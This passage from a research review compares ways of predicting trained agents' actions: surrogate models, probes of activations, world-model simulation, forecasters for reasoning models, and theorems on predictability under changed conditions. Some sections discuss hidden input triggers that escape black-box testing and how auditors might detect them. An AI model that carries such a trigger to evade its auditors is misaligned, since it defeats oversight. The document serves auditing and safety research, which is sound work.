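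Both papers tested whether people could use a tree. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, gave them a tree and the feature values for four Ms. Pac-Man states, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers, the time taken, and how much the participants trusted the tree. This measures how well people can follow the tree rather than how well they can predict the agent, since someone who follows the tree perfectly will still repeat all its errors. The features are also unnamed, so a participant can check whether "feature 12" is below 14,173 without learning anything about how the agent avoids ghosts.

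*ReShap* describes the same test with 50 people. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, the features used in Qian and Zhao's earlier tree, but *ReShap*'s own tree begins with feature 13, so the participants were apparently reading the earlier tree. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to three levels but reports the fidelity and scores of the full trees.

### ORCAID

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID for agents with continuous actions. It runs the agent, clusters the visited states, and adds a little random noise to the cluster centres. It then queries the agent at these new points, which keeps the queries close to states the agent visits. After that, it runs rounds of DAgger. ORCAID uses only the agent's actions, but it needs the environment to run both the agent and the surrogate.

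An ordinary decision tree tests one quantity at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary. ORCAID tests weighted sums of quantities, such as position and velocity, and puts a linear formula in each region instead of a fixed action. It then merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both. In MountainCar, two rules performed as well as the original network. In one region the acceleration is $0.8x+0.4$, and everywhere else it is $0.6x-0.5v-0.9$, where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity, both rescaled.

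Across nine control tasks, ORCAID's models were usually more accurate than ordinary trees, and in most tasks they were also much smaller. Cubist, an older rule-learning program, came close in accuracy but needed larger models. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues asked six language models to judge how easy the rules were to understand, so there is no evidence yet on how easily people understand them.

### What the surrogates need and how well they do

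| Surrogate | Information from the agent | Environment needed? | Fidelity | Score relative to the agent | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Actions | Yes | 97%, from action distributions | 100% | Neural network |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Actions on chosen inputs | No | Not measured | 23–100% after 50 million queries | Neural network |
| VIPER (Bastani and colleagues) | Actions, plus values or probabilities | Yes | Not reported | 100% in Pong, 96% in HalfCheetah | 769 and 9,757 nodes |
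| Atari trees (Sieusahai and Guzdial) | Recorded actions | No, once the runs are recorded | 58–99.9% on new runs | Not reported | Not reported |
| SILVER with RL-guided labelling (Qian and Zhao) | Actions and, apparently, internal features | Yes | 82.9% and 54.7% in two examples | Low at 82.9%, above 100% at 54.7% | At most 36 leaves in Ms. Pac-Man |
| *ReShap*, LunarLander tree copied from a DQN agent | Recorded actions | No, once the runs are recorded | 78% | 46% | Printed only to three levels |
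| ORCAID (Lopez-Miguel and colleagues) | Actions on chosen inputs | Yes | Squared error, usually lowest of four methods | About 100% in MountainCar | Two rules in MountainCar |

Four of these methods are strictly black-box, because they use the agent's actions but not its values, probabilities or gradients. They are the methods of Chen and colleagues, Zhuang and colleagues, Sieusahai and Guzdial, and Lopez-Miguel and colleagues. The LunarLander trees in *ReShap* are also black-box in this sense, since the Shapley values only help to explain the result. Only Zhuang and colleagues used neither the environment nor recordings from it.

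### When fidelity and score disagree

An example by Bastani and colleagues, with numbers added, shows how far fidelity and score can diverge. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of 39 squares. A door one square before the left end leads down to a prize of 60 points, and the last square on the right is worth 59.5 points. The agent walks 18 squares left and goes down through the door. It would also head for the door from almost anywhere else in the corridor.

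A surrogate that always goes left makes 20 moves before its run ends, and 19 of them match the agent's choice in the same square. Its fidelity is 95%, but it walks past the door and scores nothing. A surrogate that always goes right also makes 20 moves, and only the last matches the agent's policy, because only one move is possible there. Its fidelity is 5%, but it gets 99% of the agent's score. Measuring fidelity on the agent's own path gives nearly the same result, with 95% for the first surrogate and 0% for the second.

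Exact ties have a similar effect. Suppose an agent must cross an empty room to a square ten steps to the right and ten steps up, and always goes right first. A surrogate that goes up first takes the same number of steps and earns the same reward, but halfway through the journey the two are in opposite corners of the room. On the agent's path, the surrogate predicts the first ten moves incorrectly and the last ten correctly, so its fidelity is 50%.

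VIPER's weighting favours the surrogate that always moves right in the corridor. That choice makes sense for replacing the agent but is useless for predicting where the agent will go. The surrogate that always moves left predicts most of the agent's moves but misses the only move that determines the result. An observer who cares about the door should measure accuracy there separately.

Fidelity and score also diverge in real surrogates. In LunarLander, *ReShap*'s tree matched a DQN agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its score, while a logistic regression model matched it in 73% and earned 198%. Qian and Zhao found a logistic regression model with 82.9% fidelity and a low score in Ms. Pac-Man, and a tree with 54.7% fidelity that outscored the agent in RoadRunner. *ReShap* treats score as its main measure and fidelity as secondary, but forecasting should put fidelity first.

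### How many queries an agent with memory can require

To find out how an agent with memory behaves, an observer has to test sequences of inputs, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with their length.

Suppose an agent receives a 0 or a 1 at each step and behaves the same way unless its first 20 inputs match one particular sequence. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If nothing in the agent's behaviour reveals a partial match, each trial rules out only one of them. A tester who resets the agent's memory before each trial and tries each sequence in turn needs about 524,000 trials on average and 1,048,576 at worst. If the tester picks sequences at random instead, 1,048,576 trials still leave a 37% chance of missing the trigger, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3.1 million trials. For a 30-step trigger, there are more than a billion possible sequences.

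The tester can save steps if the agent reacts to the sequence at any point in a run. A string of 1,048,595 inputs can be constructed to contain every 20-step sequence exactly once, so one run of about a million steps replaces about a million runs of 20 steps each. The number of steps still roughly doubles with every step added to the trigger.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied this kind of problem for finite machines, which have a limited number of internal states and move between them according to their inputs. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some different machine would have produced the same outputs. An upper limit on the number of states makes it possible to identify the machine in principle, but doing so can still take many queries. The agent with the 20-step trigger needs only 22 states: 20 to count the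 correct inputs so far, one for a failed attempt and one for success.

Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) presents an algorithm that avoids this much testing with help from a teacher who knows the machine. The algorithm tests chosen sequences, forms a hypothesis about the whole machine, and submits it to the teacher. If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher supplies a sequence on which it fails. The number of questions then grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. An outside observer of a trained agent has no such teacher and must search for counterexamples by testing. For the hidden trigger, that means going through the million sequences again.

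These results concern small machines with exact rules. For machine-learning models in general, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory is not enough to determine how far an outsider can copy a model under different restrictions. Most trained agents probably have no 20-step trigger, but an observer can't rule one out with a few thousand queries. Someone who could read the 22-state machine's transition table would need to check only 44 entries.

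## Experiments that compare prediction with and without internal access

A trained neural network has a large set of weights rather than a transition table, so it is less obvious what an observer gains by looking inside. To test this, Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on the same game and predicted each agent's next five actions, both from the visible game alone and with extra information from inside the agent. For two of the agents, they also ran the agent in a learned world model to see what it would do.

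The game was Sokoban, in which the agent moves around a small walled grid and must push four boxes onto four targets. As in the earlier gridworld, the agent can't pull a box out of a corner, so one bad push can make the level impossible to finish. The levels vary widely and have more than one solution, so a predictor can't do well just by memorizing routes.

### How the four agents choose their moves

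MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to search a learned world model before every move. It simulates possible continuations, spends more simulations on the promising ones, and picks the move that began the most simulations. Chung and colleagues allowed it 100 simulations per move.

Thinker also has a learned world model, but it used reinforcement learning, rather than a programmed search, to learn which imaginary moves to try in the model before making a real one.

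DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network that runs the same layers several times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next. It has no separate world model or search procedure, but it solves more levels when it gets extra time to compute, which led its designers to argue that it had learned to plan.

The last agent, trained with the IMPALA algorithm, passes the current grid through an image-processing network and outputs a move. Chung and colleagues classed it as non-planning.

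Every agent trained for 25 million transitions (single steps of the game). The trained agents then played more levels to produce 1,000 to 50,000 transitions for training the predictors, and another 10,000 for testing on levels the predictors had not seen. Each predictor was a neural network, and the baseline received only the current grid and the agent's current action, which makes it an ordinary black-box surrogate. A forecast counted as correct only if it got all of the agent's next five actions right.

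The researchers also tested event prediction. They painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

### Plans helped much more than activations

| Agent | Internal information given to the predictor | Effect on five-action accuracy | Effect on event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The simulated path its search visited most | Rose from 40% to 87% | Large gain |
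| Thinker | All its simulated paths and a summary of the search | Gain similar to MuZero's | Large gain |
| DRC | Activations of its recurrent layers at each pass | Moderate gain | No gain |
| IMPALA | Activations of its last image-processing layer | Moderate gain | No gain |

The MuZero figures are for 50,000 training transitions and would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per action if errors were independent. The paper gives exact accuracies only for MuZero and charts the other agents' results. It describes the gains for DRC and IMPALA as moderate, although Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's gain "minimal" in their slides.

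MuZero searches again after every real move and sometimes changes its plan, which probably explains some of the remaining 13% of errors. Giving the predictor the three most-visited paths instead of one did not improve its predictions.

MuZero's predictor also receives information about the game as well as the agent. A simulated path includes the grids and rewards predicted by the world model, which was trained alongside the agent. The baseline had to learn the rules of Sokoban from at most 50,000 transitions. Some of the gain may therefore come from better knowledge of the game, especially for events, because Chung and colleagues had trained the world model to reproduce every part of the grid, including the blue square. A baseline with access to the same world model would have separated the effect of knowing the game from the effect of knowing the agent.

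The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve event prediction, probably because standing on the blue square earned no reward, so tracking it did not help the agents earn more. Event prediction improved slightly when the predictor received activations from all three blocks of IMPALA's network instead of just the last. The earlier blocks may have contained information about the blue square that was missing from the last one.

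If an agent's reward leaves out something that people care about, its activations may leave it out too, which limits their use for safety monitoring. In the box-pushing gridworld, for example, the agent never observes the penalty for cornering the box. An explicit world model has an advantage here because developers can train it to predict features that the reward ignores.

### Running the agent in a learned world model

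For DRC and IMPALA, Chung and colleagues also tried a simulation approach. They ran the agent for five steps in a learned world model and gave the resulting sequence to the predictor as extra input. One run was enough because the agents always took their highest-rated action and the world model always gave the same prediction for the same move.

Running the agent in a simulation built from the world model gave very good forecasts of its actions, better even than those for MuZero and Thinker with access to their plans. The world model was so close to the real game that the agent behaved almost identically in both. The predictor did not have to learn how the agent chose its moves, because the agent itself chose them in the simulation. The simulation also showed where the agent would go, so event prediction was excellent too.

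This is still black-box prediction, since it needs only a runnable copy of the agent. But an outsider would have to build the world model. In the experiment, the world model was trained alongside the agent on 25 million transitions, 500 times as many as the largest set used to train the predictors.

Chung and colleagues did not simulate MuZero or Thinker in this way. Those agents look several steps ahead before each move, so simulating five moves would require the world model to stay accurate for about ten steps. A simulation of MuZero might also have beaten the 87% that its plan achieved.

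### Three ways to make the world model worse

An accurate world model is realistic for Sokoban but not for a busy street, so Chung and colleagues repeated the experiments under three conditions that made the model unreliable.

| Change | Example of the model's errors |
|---|---|
| A much smaller network for the world model | A box moved through a wall, and the blue square disappeared |
| A 25% chance that each move is replaced by doing nothing | The agent gradually faded from the predicted grids |
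| The agent's displayed position is up to one step from its real one | The agent vanished from the predicted grids altogether |

Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less for predictors that used the plans of MuZero and Thinker than for those that used simulations of DRC and IMPALA. The paper's explanation is that a search can produce a useful plan without predicting the grid precisely. MuZero's search mainly needs good estimates of reward. By contrast, an agent that encounters a faded or missing figure in a simulation is in a situation it never faced in training and may do something it would never do in the real game.

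Another likely reason is that MuZero chooses its later moves by searching the same faulty model, so it often goes on to act on errors in its current plan. DRC, by contrast, never uses the world model to choose its real moves, so any error in the model makes a forecast from simulation worse without affecting what the agent does.

For predicting events, plans were more robust in some cases and simulations in others. Predicting whether the agent will reach the blue square requires the positions of both, and the damaged models often failed to track one or the other, which made the agent's intended moves less useful.

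These results need some caution. Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind for each condition, compared with three in the main experiment. They measured each method against its own earlier accuracy, and simulation started higher, so a larger fall does not necessarily mean a less accurate final forecast. Random failures also lower the highest accuracy any method can reach. The next five actions depend on whether five moves succeed, and the chance that all five do is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. A failed move doesn't always change the sequence, since an agent walking down a corridor will keep walking, but where it does, access to the agent can't reveal in advance which moves will fail.

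### Why the baseline reached only 40%

Most of MuZero's behaviour is probably predictable from outside, even though the baseline scored only 40%. Every move in Sokoban has a fixed result, the whole grid is visible, and the agents took their highest-rated action instead of choosing at random. If MuZero's search contains no randomness either, the current grid determines everything that follows. In that case, the accuracy ceiling is 100%, and all 60 points of error come from the predictor's failure to learn.

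Learning would be hard because the predictor has to reach the same result as a 100-simulation search without doing the search, and its training data covers few levels. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a DRC agent took about 36 steps per level. At that rate, 50,000 transitions cover only about 1,400 levels. The plan gives the predictor the result of the search directly. If the highest possible accuracy is 100%, this removes 47 of the 60 percentage points of error, or 78%.

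Some simple experiments would test this explanation. One could start MuZero from the same grid many times to see whether it always makes the same moves, which would directly measure the ceiling on prediction accuracy. One could then train the baseline on millions of transitions, which anyone who can run the agent and the game can easily generate. If accuracy kept rising well beyond 40%, the grid already contained the missing information. If it stopped rising, one could give the predictor a world model and let it do its own search. There would be good reason to think that MuZero's internal state holds information an outsider can't work out only if that predictor failed as well.

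### Finding plans inside DRC

Chung and colleagues suggested that DRC's activations may have given a moderate gain because they contain plans, or simply because they describe the grid in a form that is easier to learn from. Later studies show that the activations do contain plans.

Bush and colleagues looked for them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Because a linear probe can compute so little by itself, its success suggests that the network has already computed most of the answer. For each square of the grid, one type of probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it.

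In the best layer, the probes had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.93 for the four box directions and around 0.8 for the agent's own movements. Probes given only the visible contents of the same square scored zero for most directions, but this is a weak baseline because one square reveals very little about the future. Probes given the nine squares around each position scored between 0.33 and 0.42, still far below the probes trained on activations.

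Bush and colleagues edited the agent's activations in two sets of 200 levels to test whether it uses these plans. Each level had a short route and a long route, and the agent normally takes the short one. Edits to the last layer made it take the long route in 99% of attempts when the choice concerned its own path, and in 81% when it concerned a box's path. Edits based on random probes succeeded in 28% and 4% of attempts, respectively.

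A decoded plan can also show a mistake in advance. In some levels, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box waits at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. In five examples, the plan that Bush and colleagues decoded before the agent's first move included this push. Someone who assumed the agent was competent would have predicted that it would avoid this push. After several extra steps of computation, the plan changed and the agent solved the level.

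In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar DRC agent on harder levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Its overall F1 score was 86% for box directions, compared with 72% for the agent's own directions. Editing the box plan also changed the agent's behaviour far more reliably than editing the plan for its own movements. The box plan is therefore more useful than the movement plan to an overseer concerned about where a box will end up.

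### Why the gain from DRC's activations was still modest

DRC's activations revealed box moves 50 steps ahead but improved five-action forecasts only moderately. The best explanation comes from an experiment by Bush and colleagues that is close to the original task. They trained probes on all the activations in a layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, and these probes were only slightly more accurate than probes on the visible grid.

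DRC's plan resembles a map with arrows rather than a list of moves. An arrow can show that a box will move right from a certain square, but not whether the agent will move that box now or deal with another one first. To predict five actions, a predictor has to find the agent on the map, work out which path it will take first, and follow the arrows. Chung and colleagues' predictor was more flexible than a linear probe, but it had to learn all of this from at most 50,000 examples. A measure based only on the direction of each box move avoids the timing problem.

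The length of the agent's training may also have affected the predictor's accuracy. Chung and colleagues trained DRC for 25 million transitions, while Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million. Bush and colleagues found that most of the plan representation appeared early, but that it was still somewhat weaker after 50 million transitions than at the end. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million transitions. The plans in Chung and colleagues' agent were therefore probably less developed, but it is unclear how much this lowered the predictor's accuracy.

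IMPALA's smaller gain doesn't show how much comes from plans and how much from a more convenient description of the grid, because IMPALA may have been planning a little as well. It uses a residual network, and Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in an agent with that type of network.

DRC also differs from MuZero because it can act differently on the same grid, like the agent that counts its visits. Taufeeque and colleagues found that DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box and returns to exactly the same position, apparently to gain time to improve its plan. When they made the agent wait instead, it often went on to follow the same route. Some of the baseline's error for DRC therefore comes from hidden memory, and adding the recent trajectory to the input could remove part of that error.

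In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found parts of the plan that a person can read without a probe. DRC's memory consists of many grids of numbers, called channels. In some of them, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will move in a particular direction. Short-term channels predicted movements up to about ten steps ahead, long-term channels predicted later ones, and a few channels predicted only the next action, almost perfectly. When two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions, the long-term channel held the second move until the first was over.

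This separation could supply some of the missing information about timing. A good test would be to repeat the five-action experiment with these channels as the predictor's input instead of thousands of unlabelled activations. A sharp rise in accuracy would mean that the original difficulty was mainly in finding the plan among the activations, not in what DRC had computed. However, labelling the channels took careful manual inspection, and 21 of the 96 remained hard to interpret.

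### Forecasting reasoning models

Levy and colleagues trained forecasters for reasoning models that allow a related comparison, although they use one recorded response to predict a model's future answers rather than its actions in an environment. The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an openly available model, and the questions covered arithmetic, logic and factual claims.

The researchers ran the target ten times on each question to create the correct answers for training. They measured an answer's stability as the share of the other runs that gave the same answer. To measure sensitivity to the input, they removed one part of the question, ran the target ten more times, and recorded how much less often the target gave its original answer.

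The table gives rank correlations between forecasts and measured values. A score of 1 means the forecasts put the cases in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than random.

| Forecaster | Sensitivity to the input | Stability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, starting from the target's weights | 0.731 | 0.571 |
| Trained, starting from random weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Unchanged copy of the target with a trained output network | 0.245 | 0.475 |
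| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the response | 0.690 | 0.308 |
| GPT-5.4, reading the response | 0.672 | 0.305 |

When the forecaster started from random weights instead of the target's, it did much worse than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on sensitivity but still beat them on stability, which measures how well it predicts whether an answer will recur. Training on the target's past behaviour was therefore enough to beat both models on stability, even without the target's weights.

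The results also do not show that the forecaster has to start from the target's own weights. A forecaster that starts from random weights has to learn English as well as the target's behavior. Levy and colleagues did not try starting from a different trained language model, as an outsider probably would. If that worked equally well, the forecaster could be entirely black-box, since its training labels come only from repeated queries.

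Activations can be hard to use. When the researchers froze all the weights in a copy of the target and trained only a small network on its activations, the resulting forecaster did much worse on sensitivity than one trained from scratch. The information became useful only when they trained the whole copy on the task.

The trained forecaster's large overall advantage in predicting stability also depends heavily on the type of question. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better than the forecaster on factual claims (0.607 against 0.580) but much worse on logic puzzles (0.069 against 0.627), and neither did well on arithmetic. On sensitivity, the forecaster's lead over the two large models was small but statistically significant. Its leads on both tasks were larger for a second target, Qwen3.5-2B.

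In a separate set of tests, hiding the target's written reasoning from the forecaster lowered its score for stability, which measures how well it predicts whether an answer will recur, from 0.568 to 0.316. The sensitivity score fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so the forecaster could predict sensitivity almost as well from the question and answer alone.

### Language-model agents in gridworlds

Experiments with language-model agents come closer to the original task of predicting actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B as it moved around a grid. The best probe on activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning predicted its next action 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result for predicting five actions in a row was 7.3%, compared with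 0.1% for random guessing, and used activations recorded before the reasoning began.

The five-action result is far below the 87% for MuZero, though the agents and tasks are too different for a close comparison. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because a predictor that saw the grid and knew the goal would get many moves right without any activations. These figures therefore do not measure how much internal access improved prediction.

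Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used the same language model in a grid where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used its activations to estimate how much it valued each neighbouring square, then predicted that it would move to the square with the highest estimate. The predictions were right 29% of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning and 45% using activations from after it. The method was deliberately simple, so a better one might extract more from the same activations.

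Okcu and colleagues had much more success by interrupting the model at many points in its reasoning and making it choose an action immediately. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 35% to the action it would eventually take. This rose to 92% in the final quarter. The model's preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through. When the model also stated its decision in words, the forced choice almost always settled first, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

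This method needs the model's probabilities and control over where its reasoning stops, but not its activations, so it requires only grey-box access. It also gives little warning, because the action follows as soon as the reasoning ends.

The same study shows why a correct reading of an agent's knowledge may still lead to a wrong forecast. In three examples, the model walked into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. An observer who assumed that the model would act on this knowledge would have predicted a different move. Okcu and colleagues also found that inserting reasoning text from another decision often changed the action, while editing activations gave them little control over it, so a probe can find information that has little influence on what the agent does.

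The clearest comparison between activations and visible text is *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which used each to predict later events in stories. Activations predicted the next event better in all four language models tested, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a precision measure that runs from 0 to 1, but there was little evidence of an advantage further ahead. According to the paper, the text may contain the same information in a form that its simple predictors could not use. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) found that activations predict how likely a reasoning model is to behave in certain ways, but it compared these predictions with random guesses and the average rate, so it also leaves open how well an outside observer could do.

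### Whether auditors need internal access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. With the weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input are most likely to cause a failure, instead of guessing. They can also study how the system works and retrain a copy to find out what it is capable of. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests.

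The prediction experiments give some support to the view that internal signals help only if someone can interpret them. Access to MuZero's plan, which was already a sequence of moves, more than doubled the accuracy of the forecasts. The gain was much smaller for DRC, whose plan was in a form that was hard for the predictor to use. An auditor with a week to study a large file of activations may learn little.

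However, the reply applies mainly to activations, because some uses of weights require no understanding of them. Running DRC in a good world model gave better forecasts than reading MuZero's plan, and starting from OLMo's weights improved a forecaster even though nobody had interpreted them. Casper and colleagues also describe a search for harmful inputs that doesn't depend on a human-readable explanation.

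The access an auditor should ask for therefore depends on the agent. If an accurate simulator exists, a copy that runs on the auditor's own computer may be enough for routine forecasts, and the owner can keep the weights secret. If the agent plans explicitly and the simulator is poor, a log of the agent's plans is probably more valuable. The auditor would then need to check that the agent actually used the logged plans, which may again require running or inspecting the agent.

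None of these experiments measured how well internal access reveals rare failures, which is where Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest. Chung and colleagues tested average accuracy on ordinary Sokoban levels. A predictor could score perfectly on such a test, with or without access to the agent's plans, even if the agent had a 20-step trigger, as long as the trigger never appeared. To test whether internal access helps reveal such triggers, researchers would have to plant known ones in agents and compare how often auditors with different levels of access find them.

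## Proofs and tests of prediction in changed conditions

Chung and colleagues tested their predictors on new Sokoban levels of the same kind as those in the training data. An operator may also need to know what an agent will do after something has changed, such as the map, the patients it treats or the place where it usually finds its reward. The record then contains few or no examples of the new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved how much an observer can still conclude in such cases.

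### Assumptions about the agent

A behaviour clone extends the patterns in the record to new inputs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt instead treat the agent as a decision-maker with a goal and a world model, and ask what it would choose if it knew about the change. Their observer sees the agent's decisions, the information available to it and the results, including a measure of success, called utility, that runs from 0 to 1. The main theorems assume the following:

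- The agent behaves as if it had a causal model, which is a set of rules for how each quantity depends on the others and on hidden factors. From these rules one can work out what would happen if somebody set one of the quantities by hand.
- The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to this model.
- For each action, the model gives the right probabilities for everything observed in the original environment. The paper calls such an agent grounded.
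- The agent knows what has changed and takes it into account.

The assumption is only that a causal model would produce the same choices as the network, which doesn't have to contain anything that looks like one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) cites an earlier proof that an agent able to adapt to enough different changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. The proof supports this assumption well for very adaptable agents, but less well for an agent that copes only with the conditions it was trained in.

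Many trained agents don't meet the theorems' conditions. The record has to include every action, for example because the agent was still exploring, but Zhao and colleagues recorded agents that had stopped exploring. A network with fixed weights and no memory also responds to the same input in the same way, so the old record remains a good guide to its actions if no sign of the change reaches its input. The theorems matter most for agents that learn of the change and plan again.

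Suppose the change sets some quantity to the value $z$. The agent's preference gap between two actions, $d$ and $d^*$, is then

$$\Delta_{d>d^*}=\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y\mid do(z),d]-\hat{\mathbb{E}}[Y\mid do(z),d^*],$$

where $Y$ is utility, the hat marks the agent's own expectations, and $do(z)$ means that somebody sets the value from outside. If this gap is above zero in every causal model that fits the record, the agent will not choose $d^*$. An agent is weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one action in this way, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two actions, the definitions coincide.

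### One record, two causal models

The paper's main example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1, affects the result, and hidden factors such as fitness can affect both. There are five equally common types of patient. In the table, 1 is a good result and 0 is a bad one, and each pair gives the results of treatments 0 and 1, in that order.

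| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results | Model A, blood pressure set to 1 | Model B, blood pressure set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The observer can see how often each blood pressure and result occur together under each treatment, but not a patient's type. These frequencies are the same in models A and B. Under the usual conditions, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so the agent chooses treatment 1 whichever model it has.

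Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that sets blood pressure to 1. An agent with model A expects a success rate of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it stays with treatment 1. An agent with model B expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it switches to treatment 0. The agent's choice is not identifiable from the data, because both models predict the same frequencies in the patient records. Records of a million more patients from the same population would not show which model the agent has.

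The models differ only in their predictions for types 2, 3 and 5. These patients appear in the record only with blood pressure at 0, so a model can predict any result for them when it is 1. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already have blood pressure at 1. Treatment 1 works for both of them, so its success rate after the change must be between 0.4 and 1. Treatment 0 works only for type 4, so its rate must be between 0.2 and 0.8.

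The gap in favour of treatment 1 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of treatment 0 is at least 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both limits are below zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The record still gives some information, since both limits would be −1 without it.

### How common the new condition must be

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling out an action when the change sets some quantities to known values. In the simplest case, the new value occurs in the same share $p$ of the record under both actions, and the question concerns all patients together. The observer can then rule out $d^*$ if and only if, for some other action $d$,

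$$p\,g>1-p,$$

where $g$ is the amount by which $d$ did better than $d^*$, on average, in recorded cases with the new value. The left side is the advantage that the record guarantees. The right side is the most that the remaining cases could take away, if $d$ failed in all of them and $d^*$ succeeded in all of them. In the medical example, $p$ is 0.4 and $g$ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6.

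Prediction is easier when a condition is common in the record, because fewer cases have an unknown result. If 80% of patients had blood pressure at 1, with the same success rates, the left side would be 0.4 and the right side 0.2. The observer could then be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1.

To rule out an action in this simple case, the observer needs the new condition to hold already in more than two-thirds of the record when the advantage is 0.5, and in more than 91% when it is 0.1. Since $g$ can't exceed 1, the observer can never rule out an action if the condition holds in half of the record or less.

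Predictions about a subgroup are harder. Suppose that 80% of patients have blood pressure at 1, that half of those feel dizzy, and that the success rates are the same for dizzy patients. To predict the agent's choice for a dizzy patient, the observer can count only the dizzy patients at level 1 on the left side, which falls to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The right side is also 0.2, so the observer can no longer rule out treatment 0. Changing the other patients' blood pressure might make them dizzy too, and the observer has no record of how they would then respond to treatment.

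When the condition fails, the proof constructs two models that both fit the record but rank the actions differently. Without further assumptions, no analysis of the same data could determine which ranking is correct.

### Several environments and vaguer changes

Theorem 2 covers an agent observed in several environments, where experimenters may already have made part of the planned change. For example, suppose the change will fix both blood pressure and diet. In the ordinary record, 30% of patients have the new combination. In a trial that fixed blood pressure alone, 80% of patients followed the new diet. If treatment 1 has an advantage of 0.5 among the matching patients in both datasets, the ordinary record gives 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.55, which rules out neither treatment, while the trial gives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, which rules out treatment 0.

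The theorem can also combine limits from different environments, provided the agent has accurate beliefs about all of them. The lower limit for one treatment can come from one record and the upper limit for the other treatment from another. An auditor who expects a particular change should therefore look for records from places where part of that change has already happened, even if the records are small.

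Theorem 3 concerns a change that nobody has described. If the agent knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any action in any situation. The lower limit on every preference gap is −1, no matter how large the record is.

Between these extremes, the observer and the agent may know what the new population looks like but not why it differs. Theorem 4 gives a condition for ruling out actions in this case. In the example, the system moves from a group in which 40% of patients have blood pressure at 1 to an older group in which 90% do. For patients at level 1, the lower limit on the gap in favour of treatment 1 is

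$$1-\frac{2-0.4-0.2}{0.9}\approx-0.56,$$

and the limit for treatment 0 is −1. If the share were 100%, the same calculation would give the limits for the second drug, −0.4 and −0.8. Unlike Theorem 1, Theorem 4 does not always give the best possible limits, so an agent that fails its test may still be predictable. The paper also has theorems about how fair or harmful an agent believes its decisions to be.

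### Inaccurate beliefs and proxy goals

Few agents have perfectly accurate beliefs, and an agent's goal may differ from the one its developers measure. The table shows how both affect the limits in the medical example.

| Situation | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 1 | Lowest gap in favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Second drug, accurate beliefs | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Second drug, beliefs up to 0.1 from the true probabilities | −0.55 | −0.88 |
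| Second drug, agent pursues a related goal | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Older patients with blood pressure at 1 | −0.56 | −1 |
| Unspecified change | −1 | −1 |

For an agent with inaccurate beliefs, Bellot and colleagues randomly sampled probability distributions close to the true one and took the lowest gaps they found, but sampling can miss the worst case. If the agent's probability for any event can be wrong by up to 0.1 under each treatment, the exact limits are −0.6 and −0.9.

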